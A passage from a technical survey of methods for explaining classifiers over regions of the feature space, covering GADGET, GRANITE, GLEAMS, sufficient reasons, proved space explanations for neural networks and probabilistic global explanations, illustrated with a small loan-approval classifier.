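The second result is that the loss reaches zero after enough splits if the splitting features include every feature that interacts with the features of interest. In each final region, the output is then a sum in which each feature of interest contributes one curve. But the theorem doesn't limit the number of regions, and a region with a single observation automatically has zero loss, because one curve cannot differ from its own average. Even when the loss is zero in the sample, effects may differ at inputs outside it.

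Greedy search can also miss interactions that take more than one split to remove. Suppose the output is x₁x₂x₃, each feature is equally likely to be −1 or 1, and we want to explain only x₁, whose slope is x₂x₃. Splitting on x₂ or x₃ alone leaves equal numbers of positive and negative slopes on each side. Splitting on both would remove the interaction completely, but REPID would stop before making any split because no first split improves its criterion.

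### The choice of local effect

GADGET's splits depend on how it measures local effects. An ICE curve varies one feature of an input and holds the others fixed, which may produce combinations that never occur in the data, such as a high temperature in January. The classifier's output for such combinations may be arbitrary, because its training data contained nothing similar. Accumulated local effects (ALE) mostly avoid this problem by measuring the output's slope at each feature value using only inputs that already have a value close to it.

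Herbinger and colleagues tested the difference on a function in which x₁ has a slope of 3 if x₃ is positive and −3 otherwise. At correlations of up to 0.7 between x₁ and x₃, GADGET always split on x₃ first, whichever local effect it used. At a correlation of 0.9, with a neural network as the model, it still split on x₃ first in all 30 runs with ALE, but in only 70% of runs with ICE curves, and on x₁ in the rest. Even then, the network's prediction error on ordinary test data was low, so good predictions do not guarantee that the regions are right.

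Shapley values pose a different problem because they divide each interaction among the features involved. A feature receives half of a two-feature interaction but only a quarter of a four-feature one, so interactions among more features contribute less to the loss. Recomputing the values within each region helps, as it did for CohEx, because fixing one feature turns a three-feature interaction into a two-feature one.

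In another simulation, the slope of x₁ depended on four other features, and the correct tree had five regions. With boosted trees as the model, GADGET usually stopped after one split if it did not recompute the Shapley values. It made the correct second-level splits in only 10% of runs, compared with 87% when it recomputed the values and 90% when it used ICE curves. The median number of regions was two without recomputation and five with it.

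Features that do not interact can also appear to by chance, which distorts the search. To filter them out, Herbinger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the outcomes in the training data, refit the model and measure the loss. After shuffling, any variation between curves is accidental, so they keep a feature only if its original loss exceeds 95% of the losses from the shuffled data. The check requires the training data and many refits, so someone who can only query the classifier cannot use it.

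### Two classifiers

These methods usually explain a class score, such as the estimated probability of the class, because a predicted class can't rise or fall gradually. Herbinger and colleagues explained such a score for a support vector machine trained on 3,373 defendants in the COMPAS data to predict whether COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment system, rates a defendant's risk of violent reoffending as high. GADGET split first by age, at about 32, and then by the number of prior offences. These splits produced four regions and removed 86% of the variation between the ICE curves.

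The predicted risk fell quickly with age for people with few prior offences, but slowly for those with more than four. Ethnicity and gender made little difference for older defendants with few prior offences or younger ones with many. They made a larger difference for older defendants with many prior offences and younger ones with few, so an auditor looking only at the average effects would underestimate how much they matter for these two groups. These findings describe the support vector machine, not COMPAS itself.

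A spam filter with 57 features shows how the method handles more inputs. The researchers first discarded features whose ICE curves hardly differed, which left 30, and the shuffling test reduced these to 12. GADGET then split the feature space into five regions, which reduced the remaining features' interaction-related variation by 67%. A third of that variation remains, so the average curves are still inaccurate for some emails.

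Whether features interact can depend on which score is being explained. Suppose two features each add 2 to the log-odds of a class, and the log-odds are zero without them. The features do not interact on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale they do, because the first feature raises the score from 0.50 to 0.88 and the second raises it only from 0.88 to 0.98. A tree built to explain probabilities may therefore split where a tree built to explain log-odds would not. With more than two classes, each class has its own score and may need a different partition.

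### Regions in which explanation methods agree

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from disagreement between inputs to disagreement between explanation methods. It distinguishes three ways of treating interactions. A pure effect is the change in the expected output when we learn a feature's value and know no others, while a full effect is the change when we already know all the others. The Shapley value lies between the two.

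The values of v(T) computed earlier for input 110 give all three effects. For employment, the pure effect is v(S = 1) − v(∅) = 0, and the full effect is v(all three) − v(I = 1, G = 0) = 1/2.

| Feature of 110 | Pure effect | Shapley value | Full effect | All three effects, with only salaried applicants as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| I | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
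| G | −1/4 | −1/8 | 0 | 0 |

When the methods use the whole feature space as the reference, they disagree even on whether employment and the guarantor matter. They agree completely within the salaried region.

For two explanations φ₁ and φ₂, the regional disagreement in a region Ω is

R(Ω) = the average over x in Ω of Σ_j ℓ( φ₁(j) − φ₂(j) ),

where the sum runs over the features and ℓ is, for example, the square. Both explanations use only Ω as their reference. GRANITE looks for a partition that minimises the sum of R(Ω) over all regions. As printed, this sum gives a small region the same weight as a large one, unlike GADGET's loss, which adds up over inputs.

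The first theorem in *GRANITE* explains where disagreement about interactions comes from. Let Δ(T) be the pure interaction of a set of features T, which is what remains of their joint effect after subtracting the effects of all smaller sets. If two explanations use the same reference, then for every feature j

φ₁(j) − φ₂(j) = Σ_T w_T Δ(T),

where T runs over all sets of two or more features that include j. The weight w_T is the difference between the shares of the interaction that the two methods give to j. A pure effect includes none of it, a Shapley value includes 1/|T| and a full effect includes all of it. This is why each Shapley value in the table lies exactly halfway between the pure and the full effect, since the loan classifier has only interactions between pairs.

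If a region has no interactions, all three methods agree. They can also agree at a single input despite interactions, because the interactions can cancel. At 111, for instance, the pure effect, Shapley value and full effect of employment are all zero. Averaging the squared differences between the methods over a region avoids this if the features are independent there, because interactions of different sets of features then cannot cancel in the average.

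The paper's main example is the model 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, in which x₂ is equally likely to be −1 or 1. Over the whole space, the pure effect of x₁ is zero because 3x₁ and −3x₁ cancel, while the full effect is 3x₁x₂. After a split on x₂, the two effects agree, since both are 3x₁ where x₂ = 1 and −3x₁ where x₂ = −1.

The third theorem covers disagreement that comes from dependence between features. To calculate an expected output, a method can average over all values of the unknown features (a marginal reference) or only over values that tend to occur with the known ones (a conditional reference). The difference between the resulting explanations is itself an explanation, namely of

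δ(x, T) = E[ (w − 1) F(x_T, X_rest) ].

Here F is the model's output, x_T are the known values, and X_rest are the unknown features, drawn from the marginal reference. w is the ratio of how likely the unknown features' values are given x_T to how likely they are overall. If the known and unknown features are independent within a region, w is 1 everywhere and the difference is zero.

In the example, x₃ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and x₄ is normally distributed around x₃. With a marginal reference, the pure effect of x₄ is 2x₄. A conditional reference adds the expected value of x₃ given x₄, because x₃ is more likely to be 1 when x₄ is high. At x₄ = 1, this changes the effect from 2 to about 2.76. A split on x₃ removes the difference. Removing both kinds of disagreement requires splits on x₂ and x₃, which produce four regions.

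### The search and its cost

GRANITE can combine any two explanations in principle, but its implemented search compares pure and full effects because they need the fewest evaluations. Reducing the disagreement between these effects also brings Shapley values closer to both.

GRANITE starts with a sample of N inputs. For each feature, it combines the value from every input with the other features of every input and records the model's output, which takes dN² evaluations for d features. The tree search can then reuse these outputs for every possible region without querying the model again. By default, it groups each feature's values into 40 bins, tests the boundaries between bins as split points and requires at least 20 inputs in each region. After growing the tree, GRANITE removes splits that reduce the disagreement too little to justify the extra regions.

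The search time grows at most in proportion to 2^depth × d²N²B, where B is the number of bins. In tests on artificial data, computing the outputs for 1,000 inputs with 30 features took less than ten seconds. Memory is a more serious limit, since the amount needed also grows with the square of the sample size. For ten features, 1,000 inputs require ten million stored outputs, and 14,000 inputs require almost two billion. Herbinger and colleagues therefore search for regions in a sample of one or two thousand inputs, which may include few examples of a rare kind of behaviour. They can then use more data to compute the final explanations for those regions.

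### Hourly bicycle rentals

The main test uses data on about 17,000 hours of bicycle rentals, with ten features describing the time and the weather. Like the paper's other applications, this is a regression task, so the results show how well the method works for a numerical output such as a class score. Herbinger and colleagues learned the regions on training data and measured the disagreement on test data, averaging over five runs. The table shows how much disagreement remained for a model of boosted trees. A tree of depth 1 splits the feature space into at most two regions, and one of depth 3 into at most eight.

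| Explanations compared | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual and average curves | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Importance with and without interactions | 42% | 16% | 6% |
| Average curves with a marginal and a conditional reference | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Importance with a marginal and a conditional reference | 26% | 6% | 3% |

Neural networks and random forests gave almost the same results for individual and average curves, with 3% and 4% remaining at depth 3. A few splits can therefore make average curves far more representative on these data. The test does not compare GRANITE with earlier methods, so it does not show that GRANITE finds better regions. It also measures the quantity that the search minimises, so a large reduction is to be expected.

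In one analysis of rentals, GRANITE found three regions that make sense, splitting on the hour and on whether it was a working day. On working days, rentals peak during the rush hours, and on other days they peak in the afternoon. Early in the morning on a working day, the curves for all features are flat. The average curves for the whole data set hid this because they combined the early hours with weather and dates from the rest of the data.

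A feature used for splitting can seem unimportant inside the regions. In the whole data set, "working day" ranked second by permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling a feature worsens the predictions. The conditional version gave it no importance because the weekday and holiday features together determine it. After GRANITE split on it, both measures gave it no importance in any region. Employment likewise has no effect within either half of the loan applicants, although it determines which half an applicant belongs to. Readers therefore need to look at the tree's split conditions as well as the effects in its regions.

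### Smooth interactions

One split is enough when an effect changes abruptly, as it does with employment or working days. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that the method may need many regions when the effect changes gradually. Suppose the output is x₁x₂, so the slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, and x₂ is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Cutting the range of x₂ into k equal parts leaves 1/k² of the variance in slope, so we need ten regions to reduce it to 1%. If the output is x₁(x₂ + x₃), a grid over x₂ and x₃ needs a hundred regions for the same accuracy.

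GRANITE can reduce the number of regions by leaving simple interactions in the explanation. In one of the paper's examples, the output is x₁ + 0.7x₁x₂ if x₃ is zero or positive and −x₁ + 0.7x₁x₄ otherwise. If GRANITE only has to remove interactions of three or more features, it splits once, at x₃ = 0. Each region still contains a product of two features, which a reader can study in a plot of those features.

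This also helped with a simulated robot arm with eight joint angles as features. Removing all interactions gave eight regions with eight curves each, or 64 plots. When GRANITE allowed pairs, it needed only four regions, although two of them still had strong higher-order interactions. The effect of one pair had opposite signs in two regions, which a single plot for the whole space would have hidden. But each region has up to 28 pairs to examine, so fewer regions do not necessarily make the description shorter.

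### Fitting a simple model in each region

GLEAMS (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) takes another approach. It divides the feature space and fits a simple, interpretable model directly to the classifier's outputs in each region. Together, these models can explain single predictions as well as the whole classifier. They also predict an output for every input, so we can measure their fidelity. A set of average curves gives such predictions only after we add the curves together.

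For the loan classifier, this approach can find the same regions as GADGET. The best linear model of the whole space has a mean squared error of 1/8. Splitting on income or the guarantor and fitting a linear model on each side reduces the error to 1/16, while splitting on employment reduces it to zero. An ordinary decision tree predicts a constant in each leaf, so splitting on employment does not immediately reduce its error. The boundaries therefore depend on which simple model is used inside the regions.

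Linear models can also require splits where there are no interactions. If the output is x₁², the curve for the effect of x₁ is the same for every input, so GADGET makes no split, but a method with linear models has to cut the curve into many short pieces. Fitting an additive model in each region, with a flexible curve for every feature, avoids this because only interactions then require further splits.

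If a region has no interactions left, its average curves sum to the classifier's output up to a constant. If some interactions remain and the features are correlated, a fitted additive model usually predicts the output better than this sum. It also needs fewer classifier outputs, one for each sampled input instead of the dN² that GRANITE computes.

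## Combining only explanations proved to hold over a region

Most of the methods so far check their descriptions on sampled inputs, so a description can be wrong for an input that was not sampled. A sufficient reason holds for every input that matches it, so the explanation of one input is already a correct statement about a region. For example, if {S = 1, I = 1} guarantees approval for applicant 110, it guarantees approval for every other applicant with those two values. If we join several such reasons for the same class with "or", the result still cannot give that class to an input that the classifier assigns to another class. Averaging, clustering and merging rules without proofs do not guarantee this.

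### Class formulas and sufficient reasons

Darwiche represents each class by a class formula, which is true of exactly the inputs in the class. For the loan classifier, the class formula for approval is "S = 1 and I = 1, or S = 0 and G = 1". A prime implicant of this formula is a minimal set of feature values that makes it true. Darwiche and Hirth define an input's sufficient reasons as the prime implicants that match its values.

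Suppose we collect the sufficient reasons of every input in a class and join them with "or". The result is equivalent to the class formula, which we can prove in two steps:

- Every input that meets one of the reasons is in the class, because the reason guarantees the class.
- Every input in the class meets at least one of the reasons. Its complete list of feature values guarantees its class. We drop values one at a time for as long as the remaining ones still guarantee it. What is left is a sufficient reason, and the input meets it.

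For the loan classifier, the approved inputs have these reasons:

| Approved input | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|
| 110 | {S = 1, I = 1} |
| 111 | {S = 1, I = 1} and {I = 1, G = 1} |
| 011 | {S = 0, G = 1} and {I = 1, G = 1} |
| 001 | {S = 0, G = 1} |

There are three different reasons. One of them, {I = 1, G = 1}, which CFIRE also found, covers two of the four approved inputs, as many as either of the others. But the other two together cover all four, so it adds nothing to the description of the class. It also doesn't show the role of employment.

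Darwiche and Hirth call a prime implicant redundant if the remaining ones are equivalent to the formula, but they warn that leaving out redundant reasons can make explanations incomplete. Applicant 111 would still be approved if she lost her salaried job. The reason {I = 1, G = 1} guarantees this, although it is redundant in the formula for the class. Her complete reason, which joins all her sufficient reasons, is "I = 1, and S = 1 or G = 1", so she needs the high income and either the salary or the guarantor.

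The two reasons that are enough, all three reasons, and a list of the four approved inputs are equally exact descriptions of approval, so exactness does not determine which is the most informative. Darwiche notes a similar problem with single decisions. The most general condition that an input meets and that guarantees its class is the class formula itself, so without a further restriction every member of the class would get the same explanation. The complete reason avoids this by using only values that the input has.

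Removing redundant reasons does not always produce a short description either. Suppose a classifier approves an input if at least 11 of its 21 binary features are 1. Any 11 features with the value 1 form a sufficient reason, so there are 352,716 of them. None is redundant, because an input with exactly 11 ones has only one sufficient reason. Yet "at least 11 of the 21 features are 1" describes the same class in one line.

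### Features with more than two values

An ordinary sufficient reason fixes one value for each feature it mentions, so its region can be unnecessarily small if features have several values. In *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, Ji and Darwiche (2023) give the example of an overweight patient who is at least 55, has blood type A and is classified as susceptible to a disease. One sufficient reason is that she is at least 55 and has blood type A, but the result would have been the same with blood type B. A general sufficient reason can include both blood types: the patient is at least 55 and has blood type A or B.

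Darwiche's tree for age and body mass index (BMI) shows the difference. For a 42-year-old with a BMI of 28, the only ordinary sufficient reason is an age of at least 40 and a BMI from 27 to just under 30. These are the person's own two intervals, so the explanation does not generalise beyond them. The two general reasons are an age of at least 18 with a BMI of at least 27, and an age of at least 40 with a BMI of at least 25.

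For the whole class "yes", the ordinary reasons are a BMI of at least 30 and three separate combinations of one age interval and one BMI interval. The general reasons are:

- BMI of at least 30
- age of at least 18 and BMI of at least 27
- age of at least 40 and BMI of at least 25

Both descriptions are exact, but only the second makes it obvious that the required BMI falls with age.

### Proved regions for neural networks

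Intervals are easy to get from a decision tree but not from a neural network with continuous features. If a sufficient reason fixes a patient's cholesterol at exactly 233, the region it covers has no volume. Labbaf and colleagues therefore use space explanations. A space explanation of class c is any formula φ such that the classifier assigns c to every input satisfying φ. The formula can contain inequalities that relate several features, such as age and cholesterol, so the region need not be a box. Joining two space explanations of the same class with "or" gives another space explanation of that class.

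To find a space explanation, Labbaf and colleagues write a formula ψ that encodes the network, the permitted feature values and the condition that the class is not c. They then take an input s that the network assigns to c. The statement "x = s" contradicts ψ, and a logic solver can prove it. From this proof they extract a Craig interpolant, which is a formula that

1. follows from "x = s",
2. contradicts ψ, and
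3. uses only variables that occur in both, which here are the features.

The first condition ensures that the region contains s. The second ensures that the network assigns every input in the region to c.

Many interpolants can meet these conditions. For applicant 110, an interpolant could describe any set of inputs that contains 110 and no denied input, from 110 alone to the whole approved region. Which one results depends on how the algorithm derives it from the proof. Logicians call a formula stronger if it is true of fewer inputs, and Labbaf and colleagues compared algorithms that produce stronger and weaker interpolants.

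They tested three networks: one for heart attack risk with 13 features and 50 hidden units, one for seven levels of obesity with 15 features and 40 hidden units, and one for handwritten digits with 784 pixels and 200 hidden units. The table shows the average number of inequalities in an explanation and, in brackets, the share of features that the explanation no longer fixes at their original values.

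| Interpolants | Heart attack risk | Obesity | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 20 (0%) | 29 (0%) | 927 (0%) |
| Intermediate | 51 (100%) | 46 (100%) | 209 (100%) |
| Weakest | 198 (100%) | 64 (100%) | 67,331 (100%) |

The strongest interpolants describe only the original input. The others leave all the features free, but a feature counts as free even if it can change only slightly, so these percentages do not measure the size of the region. The method takes less than half a second per input for the two medical networks and about ten seconds for the digits.

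Labbaf and colleagues also computed box-shaped explanations for the heart attack network. These freed 79% of the features and had about nine conditions, but took 40 solver calls instead of one. Neither kind was always more general, since the regions usually overlapped without one containing the other.

The main problem is that the raw formulas are too complicated to read, as Labbaf and colleagues acknowledge. Removing every unnecessary inequality reduced one set of heart attack explanations from 51 inequalities to about four on average, but raised the time per input from 0.04 to 17 seconds. For the other two networks, this exceeded the two-hour limit. Another option is to let only two features vary and keep the rest fixed. One such explanation shows a high risk with increasing age and decreasing blood pressure, but its guarantee covers only people who share the patient's values on the other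 eleven features.

Combining these explanations into a description of a class would be even harder. The heart attack data contain 303 people, so one intermediate explanation for each would produce about 15,000 inequalities across the two classes. Some explanations would be redundant, because a single region often contains several people. The proofs guarantee a precision of 1, but even the full collection might leave parts of each class uncovered, and the experiments do not measure how much of a class the regions cover together.

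### The cost of exact explanation

To prove that a set of feature values is sufficient, we have to show that no combination of values for the other features changes the class. We can find a minimal reason with one such check per feature, by starting with all the values and trying to drop each in turn. Finding the smallest reason is harder, because an input can have exponentially many minimal ones.

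Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, compare this task with finding a global sufficient reason. This is a set of features, without particular values, such that any two inputs that agree on these features receive the same class. They prove that a classifier has only one minimal set of this kind.

A short argument shows this for binary features. Call a feature relevant if changing it alone changes the class of at least one input. A global sufficient reason must contain every relevant feature. The relevant features are also enough, because two inputs that agree on them differ only in irrelevant features, and changing those one at a time never changes the class.

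This makes the global task easier for some classifiers and harder for others:

| Classifier | Smallest sufficient reason for one input | Smallest global sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-hard | in coNP |

Polynomial time means an efficient algorithm exists. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and computer scientists believe Σ₂ᵖ-hard problems are harder still.

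For a decision tree, we can test whether a feature is relevant by comparing pairs of leaves. The feature is relevant if two leaves have different classes and their conditions conflict on no other feature. For a linear model, explaining one input is easy because we can keep the values that contribute most until the others can no longer reverse the result. But a feature with a small weight is relevant only if some combination of the others brings the score close enough to the threshold for that feature to change the class, and finding such a combination is hard. For a neural network, we can prove that more than k features are necessary by giving, for each of k + 1 features, two inputs that differ only in that feature and receive different classes. Because this proof is short, the global problem is in coNP.

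However, a global sufficient reason contains much less information than a class formula. For the loan classifier it is {S, I, G}, which shows that all three features matter but not how they determine approval. The favourable results for trees and neural networks therefore do not make it easier to describe a class, which requires feature values as well as feature names.

### Reasons that hold with high probability

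Exact sufficient reasons are often long because a single rare exception can make another feature necessary. In *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) allow exceptions and estimate their probability. Let z be some of an input's feature values. The same-decision probability, SDP(z), is the probability that the class stays the same if we keep z and draw the other features from their distribution given z. A sufficient reason has an SDP of 1. For applicant 110 and the uniform distribution, {I = 1} has an SDP of 3/4.

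Anchors have a similar aim, but they estimate this probability from artificial changes to the input. Wang and colleagues instead learn a model of the data distribution, so that unrealistic combinations of features get little weight. Their guarantee depends on how accurate that model is.

Computing the SDP exactly is NP-hard even for naive Bayes models, which are among the simplest probabilistic classifiers. Wang and colleagues therefore choose at most k feature values that maximise the expected prediction EP(z), the classifier's average score when z is known. For some combinations of classifier and distribution, this average is easy to compute. It also gives a lower bound on the SDP. Let T be the score needed for the class, and U the highest score possible given z. Inputs that keep the class have scores of at most U and the others have scores below T, so

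EP(z) ≤ SDP(z) × U + (1 − SDP(z)) × T, and hence SDP(z) ≥ (EP(z) − T) / (U − T).

For {I = 1} in the loan example, EP is 3/4 and U is 1. With T = 1/2, the bound is 1/2, while the true SDP is 3/4. The bound never exceeds the true SDP but can be well below it.

When explanations allow exceptions, their combination can be much less precise than any one of them. Suppose 19 rules for approval all apply to the same 19 approved applicants, and each rule also applies to a different denied applicant. Each rule is right for 19 of the 20 applicants it covers, a precision of 95%. Joined with "or", the rules cover 19 approved and 19 denied applicants, so the precision falls to 50%. This cannot happen with exact reasons, which allow no exceptions. A description made of probabilistic reasons therefore needs a guarantee for the whole combination.

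### One set of features for the whole space

*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* provides a guarantee of this kind for the cells defined by a set K of at most k features. The relevance of K is the probability that the classifier gives the same class to a random input x and a second random input z from the same cell:

relevance(K) = P( f(x) = f(z) ), where z agrees with x on K.

The error of K is 1 minus its relevance. With two classes, the error is never more than 1/2. For the loan classifier and the uniform distribution, the errors are:

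| K | Error |
|---|---|
| no features | 1/2 |
| {S} | 1/2 |
| {I} or {G} | 3/8 |
| any two features | 1/4 |
| all three features | 0 |

Adding employment does not reduce the error if we know no other feature, but it reduces the error by 1/8 if we know I, and by 1/4 if we know both I and G. Its benefit grows with the number of features already known. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that global sufficient reasons have this property, called supermodularity, when the features are independent. It also proves that adding a feature never makes a global reason worse, even if the features are dependent. Local reasons have neither property. For applicant 110, for example, adding G = 0 to {I = 1} lowers the SDP from 3/4 to 1/2.

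According to *Unifying Formal Explanations*, these properties make it possible to efficiently compute global explanations with proven guarantees, even for neural networks, while computing the local versions remains NP-hard. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* describes the algorithm as a greedy search that adds one feature at a time. Its guarantee applies to distributions based on a fixed data set, which covers only a tiny part of the space when there are many features. A greedy search can also miss features that help only in combination, as it would if it had to choose employment first.

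The alternative in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* is to write the classifier's output as a sum of products of features. If we code approval and every "yes" as 1, and denial and every "no" as −1, the loan classifier is

f = (i + g + s·i − s·g) / 2.

When the features are independent, the error of K depends only on the terms whose features all belong to K:

error(K) = (1 − the sum of these terms' squared coefficients) / 2.

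For K = {S, I}, these terms are i/2 and s·i/2. Their squared coefficients sum to 1/2, which gives an error of 1/4, as in the table. The formula counts interactions such as s·i in full, even when a feature has no effect by itself.

The algorithm queries the classifier to estimate the large coefficients, discards features with little weight in them, and then tries every set of at most k of the remaining features. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the chosen set is at most ε above that of the best set of this size. The running time is polynomial in the number of features d, in ln(1/δ) and in (ck/ε)^k, where c is the largest number of values a feature can have. It therefore grows quickly with k. The guarantee requires the features to be discrete and independent.

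In one test, a single feature was useful by itself, but an exact description also required a group of features that were useful only together. The algorithm found all the features in each of 40 runs. Greedy search usually chose the single feature and stopped. On nine real data sets with 8 to 20 features, the algorithm found the best set for a neural network in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for greedy search. The algorithm took up to 41 minutes for five features on the data sets reported in detail, while greedy search took less than a second.

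These results are better than the guarantee used in the tests, which was very weak. The tests set ε to 0.35 and used a hundredth of the samples that the theorem requires. For the German credit data, the best three features have an error of 0.247. Adding 0.35 gives more than 1/2, so every set of features would satisfy the guarantee, including the empty one. The error of 0.247 also means that about a quarter of random pairs from the same cell receive different classes, so even the best explanation of its size can leave much of the classifier's behaviour unexplained.

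The independence assumption causes a problem in the COMPAS data. The three selected features are whether a defendant is over 31, is under 25, and had more than two prior offences. Treating these as independent gives a positive probability to people who are both over 31 and under 25. Two of the eight cells contain only such people, so part of the measured relevance concerns defendants who cannot exist.

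### Proved explanations with unproved rules

A compromise that requires less computation is to prove the local explanations but not the rules derived from them. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* does this for a classifier that labels nodes in a graph. In three of its four data sets, the nodes are scientific articles and the links are citations. The classifier predicts an article's topic from its words and those of articles up to two links away.

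The classifier's scores are linear, which makes the proofs easy. Let δ_w be the amount that a word w adds to the predicted topic's lead over a rival topic. A set of words K is sufficient if, for every rival,

Σ_{w in K} δ_w + Σ_{w not in K} min(0, δ_w) ≥ 0.

The second sum is the worst case, in which we erase all the other words that help the predicted topic and keep those that count against it. For example, if three words contribute 5, 2 and −3, the first is sufficient because 5 − 3 = 2. The method starts with all the words and drops each one if the remaining words are still sufficient without it.

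These proofs cover fewer changes than an ordinary sufficient reason does, because they allow for erasing words but not for adding them. In the example, adding a word with a contribution of −5 could change the topic even if the first word stayed.

To obtain global rules, the method records which words occur in each node's explanation and how many links each word is from the node. It then fits a decision tree of at most 12 levels to the classifier's predictions, and each path through the tree becomes a rule. The table compares the results with LogicXGNN, another rule-based method for graph classifiers.

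| Data set | Average size of a local explanation | Agreement with the classifier (rules) | LogicXGNN (rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 67 | 90.7% (77) | 78.6% (318) |
| Citeseer | 62 | 83.5% (72) | 76.6% (445) |
| PubMed | 629 | 99.9% (31) | 69.7% (153) |
| BAShapes (artificial) | 4 | 100% (6) | 100% (4) |

The rules are far more compact than the local explanations, but they are not proved to match the classifier. On Cora, they disagree with it on 9.3% of the test articles, although every local explanation they combine is proved.

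Even the 90.7% calls for caution, because the tree receives only the words in an article's explanation. The method selects these words to support the topic the classifier has already predicted, so they contain information about that prediction. A reader cannot use the rules to predict a new article's topic from its text, because applying them requires first running the classifier and explaining its prediction. Fitting the same tree directly to the words in the articles would show how much of the agreement depends on this selection.

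## Whether the predicted class is the right unit

CFIRE and the class formula describe one predicted class at a time, while GADGET and R-LOCO form regions that contain both approvals and denials. For the loan classifier, the choice is between describing the four approved applicants and describing the four salaried ones.

The main advantage of grouping inputs by predicted class is that the classifier already assigns every input to a class, so two analysts with the same inputs always get the same groups. Grouping inputs by the similarity of their explanations, by contrast, depends on the analyst's choice of distance measure and number of groups.

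People also tend to ask about outcomes. A regulator may want to know who gets refused, and a description of the denied class answers that directly. But a description doesn't have to be organised by class to answer such a question. Someone who knows that the decision depends on income for salaried applicants and on having a guarantor for everyone else can work out that the classifier refuses salaried applicants without a high income and unsalaried applicants without a guarantor.

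### Same class, different reasons

Applicants 110 and 001 are both approved, but they differ in all three features, and the sufficient reason for approving one does not apply to the other. Applicants 110 and 100 receive different classes, but the same rule, that a salaried applicant needs a high income, decides both cases. Grouping by class therefore puts 110 with 001 rather than with 100, the applicant decided by the same rule.

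Mullins points out that an explanation of one input applies to another input of the same class only if the second input lies in the region that the explanation covers. His example is two inputs of the same class in a decision tree, one of which lies in a small region that the tree has overfitted. The explanation of that input covers much less of the space than the explanation of the other.

A decision region can also consist of separate pieces, but the number of pieces does not reliably indicate the number of reasons for the prediction. The earlier classifier with the positive class {00, 11} has two pieces, but one short description covers both: the two features are equal. The approved loan applicants form a single piece with two routes to approval. The path-finding experiments in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* do not establish the number of reasons either, because a path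 within a class could connect two photographs that the network classifies by entirely different features.

Another difficulty is that many classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. If the bank raises the threshold, some applicants move from one class to the other, and a description organised by class needs revising even though the function that produces the score has not changed.

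### Three calculations inside the approved class

The loan classifier illustrates the problems with explaining a class using only its own members. We derived the results below for eight equally likely inputs rather than finding them by experiment, but the problems are general.

The first problem, which already came up with CohEx, is that the label is constant inside a decision region. Suppose we explain applicant 110 and average only over approved applicants who share the known values. Then v(T) = 1 for every set T, so learning another feature never changes the expected output and all three Shapley values are zero. LIME would have the same problem, because a linear model fitted to identical outputs gives every feature a coefficient of zero. An informative explanation of the label therefore has to use some inputs from outside the class.

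A marginal reference uses such inputs even if we did not intend it to. It takes the known values from 110 and the rest from another approved applicant. Taking S from 110 and I and G from 001 gives 101, an applicant the classifier denies. Taking I and G from each of the other three approved applicants gives 110 once and 111 twice, so v(S = 1) is 3/4 instead of 1. The table compares the resulting Shapley values of 110 with those for other references.

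| Reference for applicant 110 | φ_S | φ_I | φ_G | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants who share the known values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All approved applicants, with mixing | 1/8 | 1/8 | −1/4 | 0 |
| All denied applicants, with mixing | 3/8 | 5/8 | 0 | 1 |
| All eight applicants, with mixing | 1/4 | 3/8 | −1/8 | 1/2 |

The nonzero values in the second row come entirely from mixed applicants whom the classifier denies. They measure how 110 differs from other approved applicants, which does not explain why the classifier approved her. The third row is closer to what most people want to know, because it compares her with denied applicants. It also gives the guarantor zero, which is correct for a salaried applicant.

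The last row repeats the values from the beginning and is the average of the two rows above it. The misleading −1/8 for the guarantor therefore comes entirely from comparing 110 with other approved applicants.

Even with denied applicants as the reference, the class average does not show the two routes. The mean attributions over all four approvals become 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8, twice the earlier means.

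The third problem is that selecting a class can make independent features dependent. Income and having a guarantor are independent over all eight inputs, but not among the four approvals. An applicant without a high income needs a guarantor to be approved, whereas only two of the three approved applicants with a high income have one. This effect is called Berkson's paradox. An analyst who sees only approvals might wrongly conclude that, among applicants in general, those with low incomes are more likely to have guarantors.

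Because of this dependence, marginal and conditional references differ within the approved class, although they agree on the whole space, as the first two rows of the table show. If we draw S, I and G separately with the frequencies they have among approvals (1/2, 3/4 and 3/4), the classifier denies a quarter of the resulting applicants. Selecting the salaried applicants does not cause this problem. Half of them have a high income, half have a guarantor and a quarter have both, so income and guarantor status remain independent.

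Explaining the score instead of the label avoids the zeros, because scores can vary within a class. Suppose the classifier gives 110 a score of 0.8 and 111 a score of 0.9, and approves anyone above 0.5. If these two applicants are the reference, the mean score is 0.85, so for 111 the guarantor receives 0.05 and the other features receive zero. This correctly explains why 111 has the higher score, but a guarantor never determines whether a salaried applicant is approved. Explaining the score within a class can therefore show what strengthens an approval, but to find out what produces one, we need a reference that includes denials.

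### Clustering heatmaps within a class

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known evidence that a classifier can predict the same class for different reasons. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The study compares two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs containing 20 kinds of object. One is a deep neural network pretrained on the much larger ImageNet collection. The other is a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that applies a linear model to a statistical summary of small image patches.

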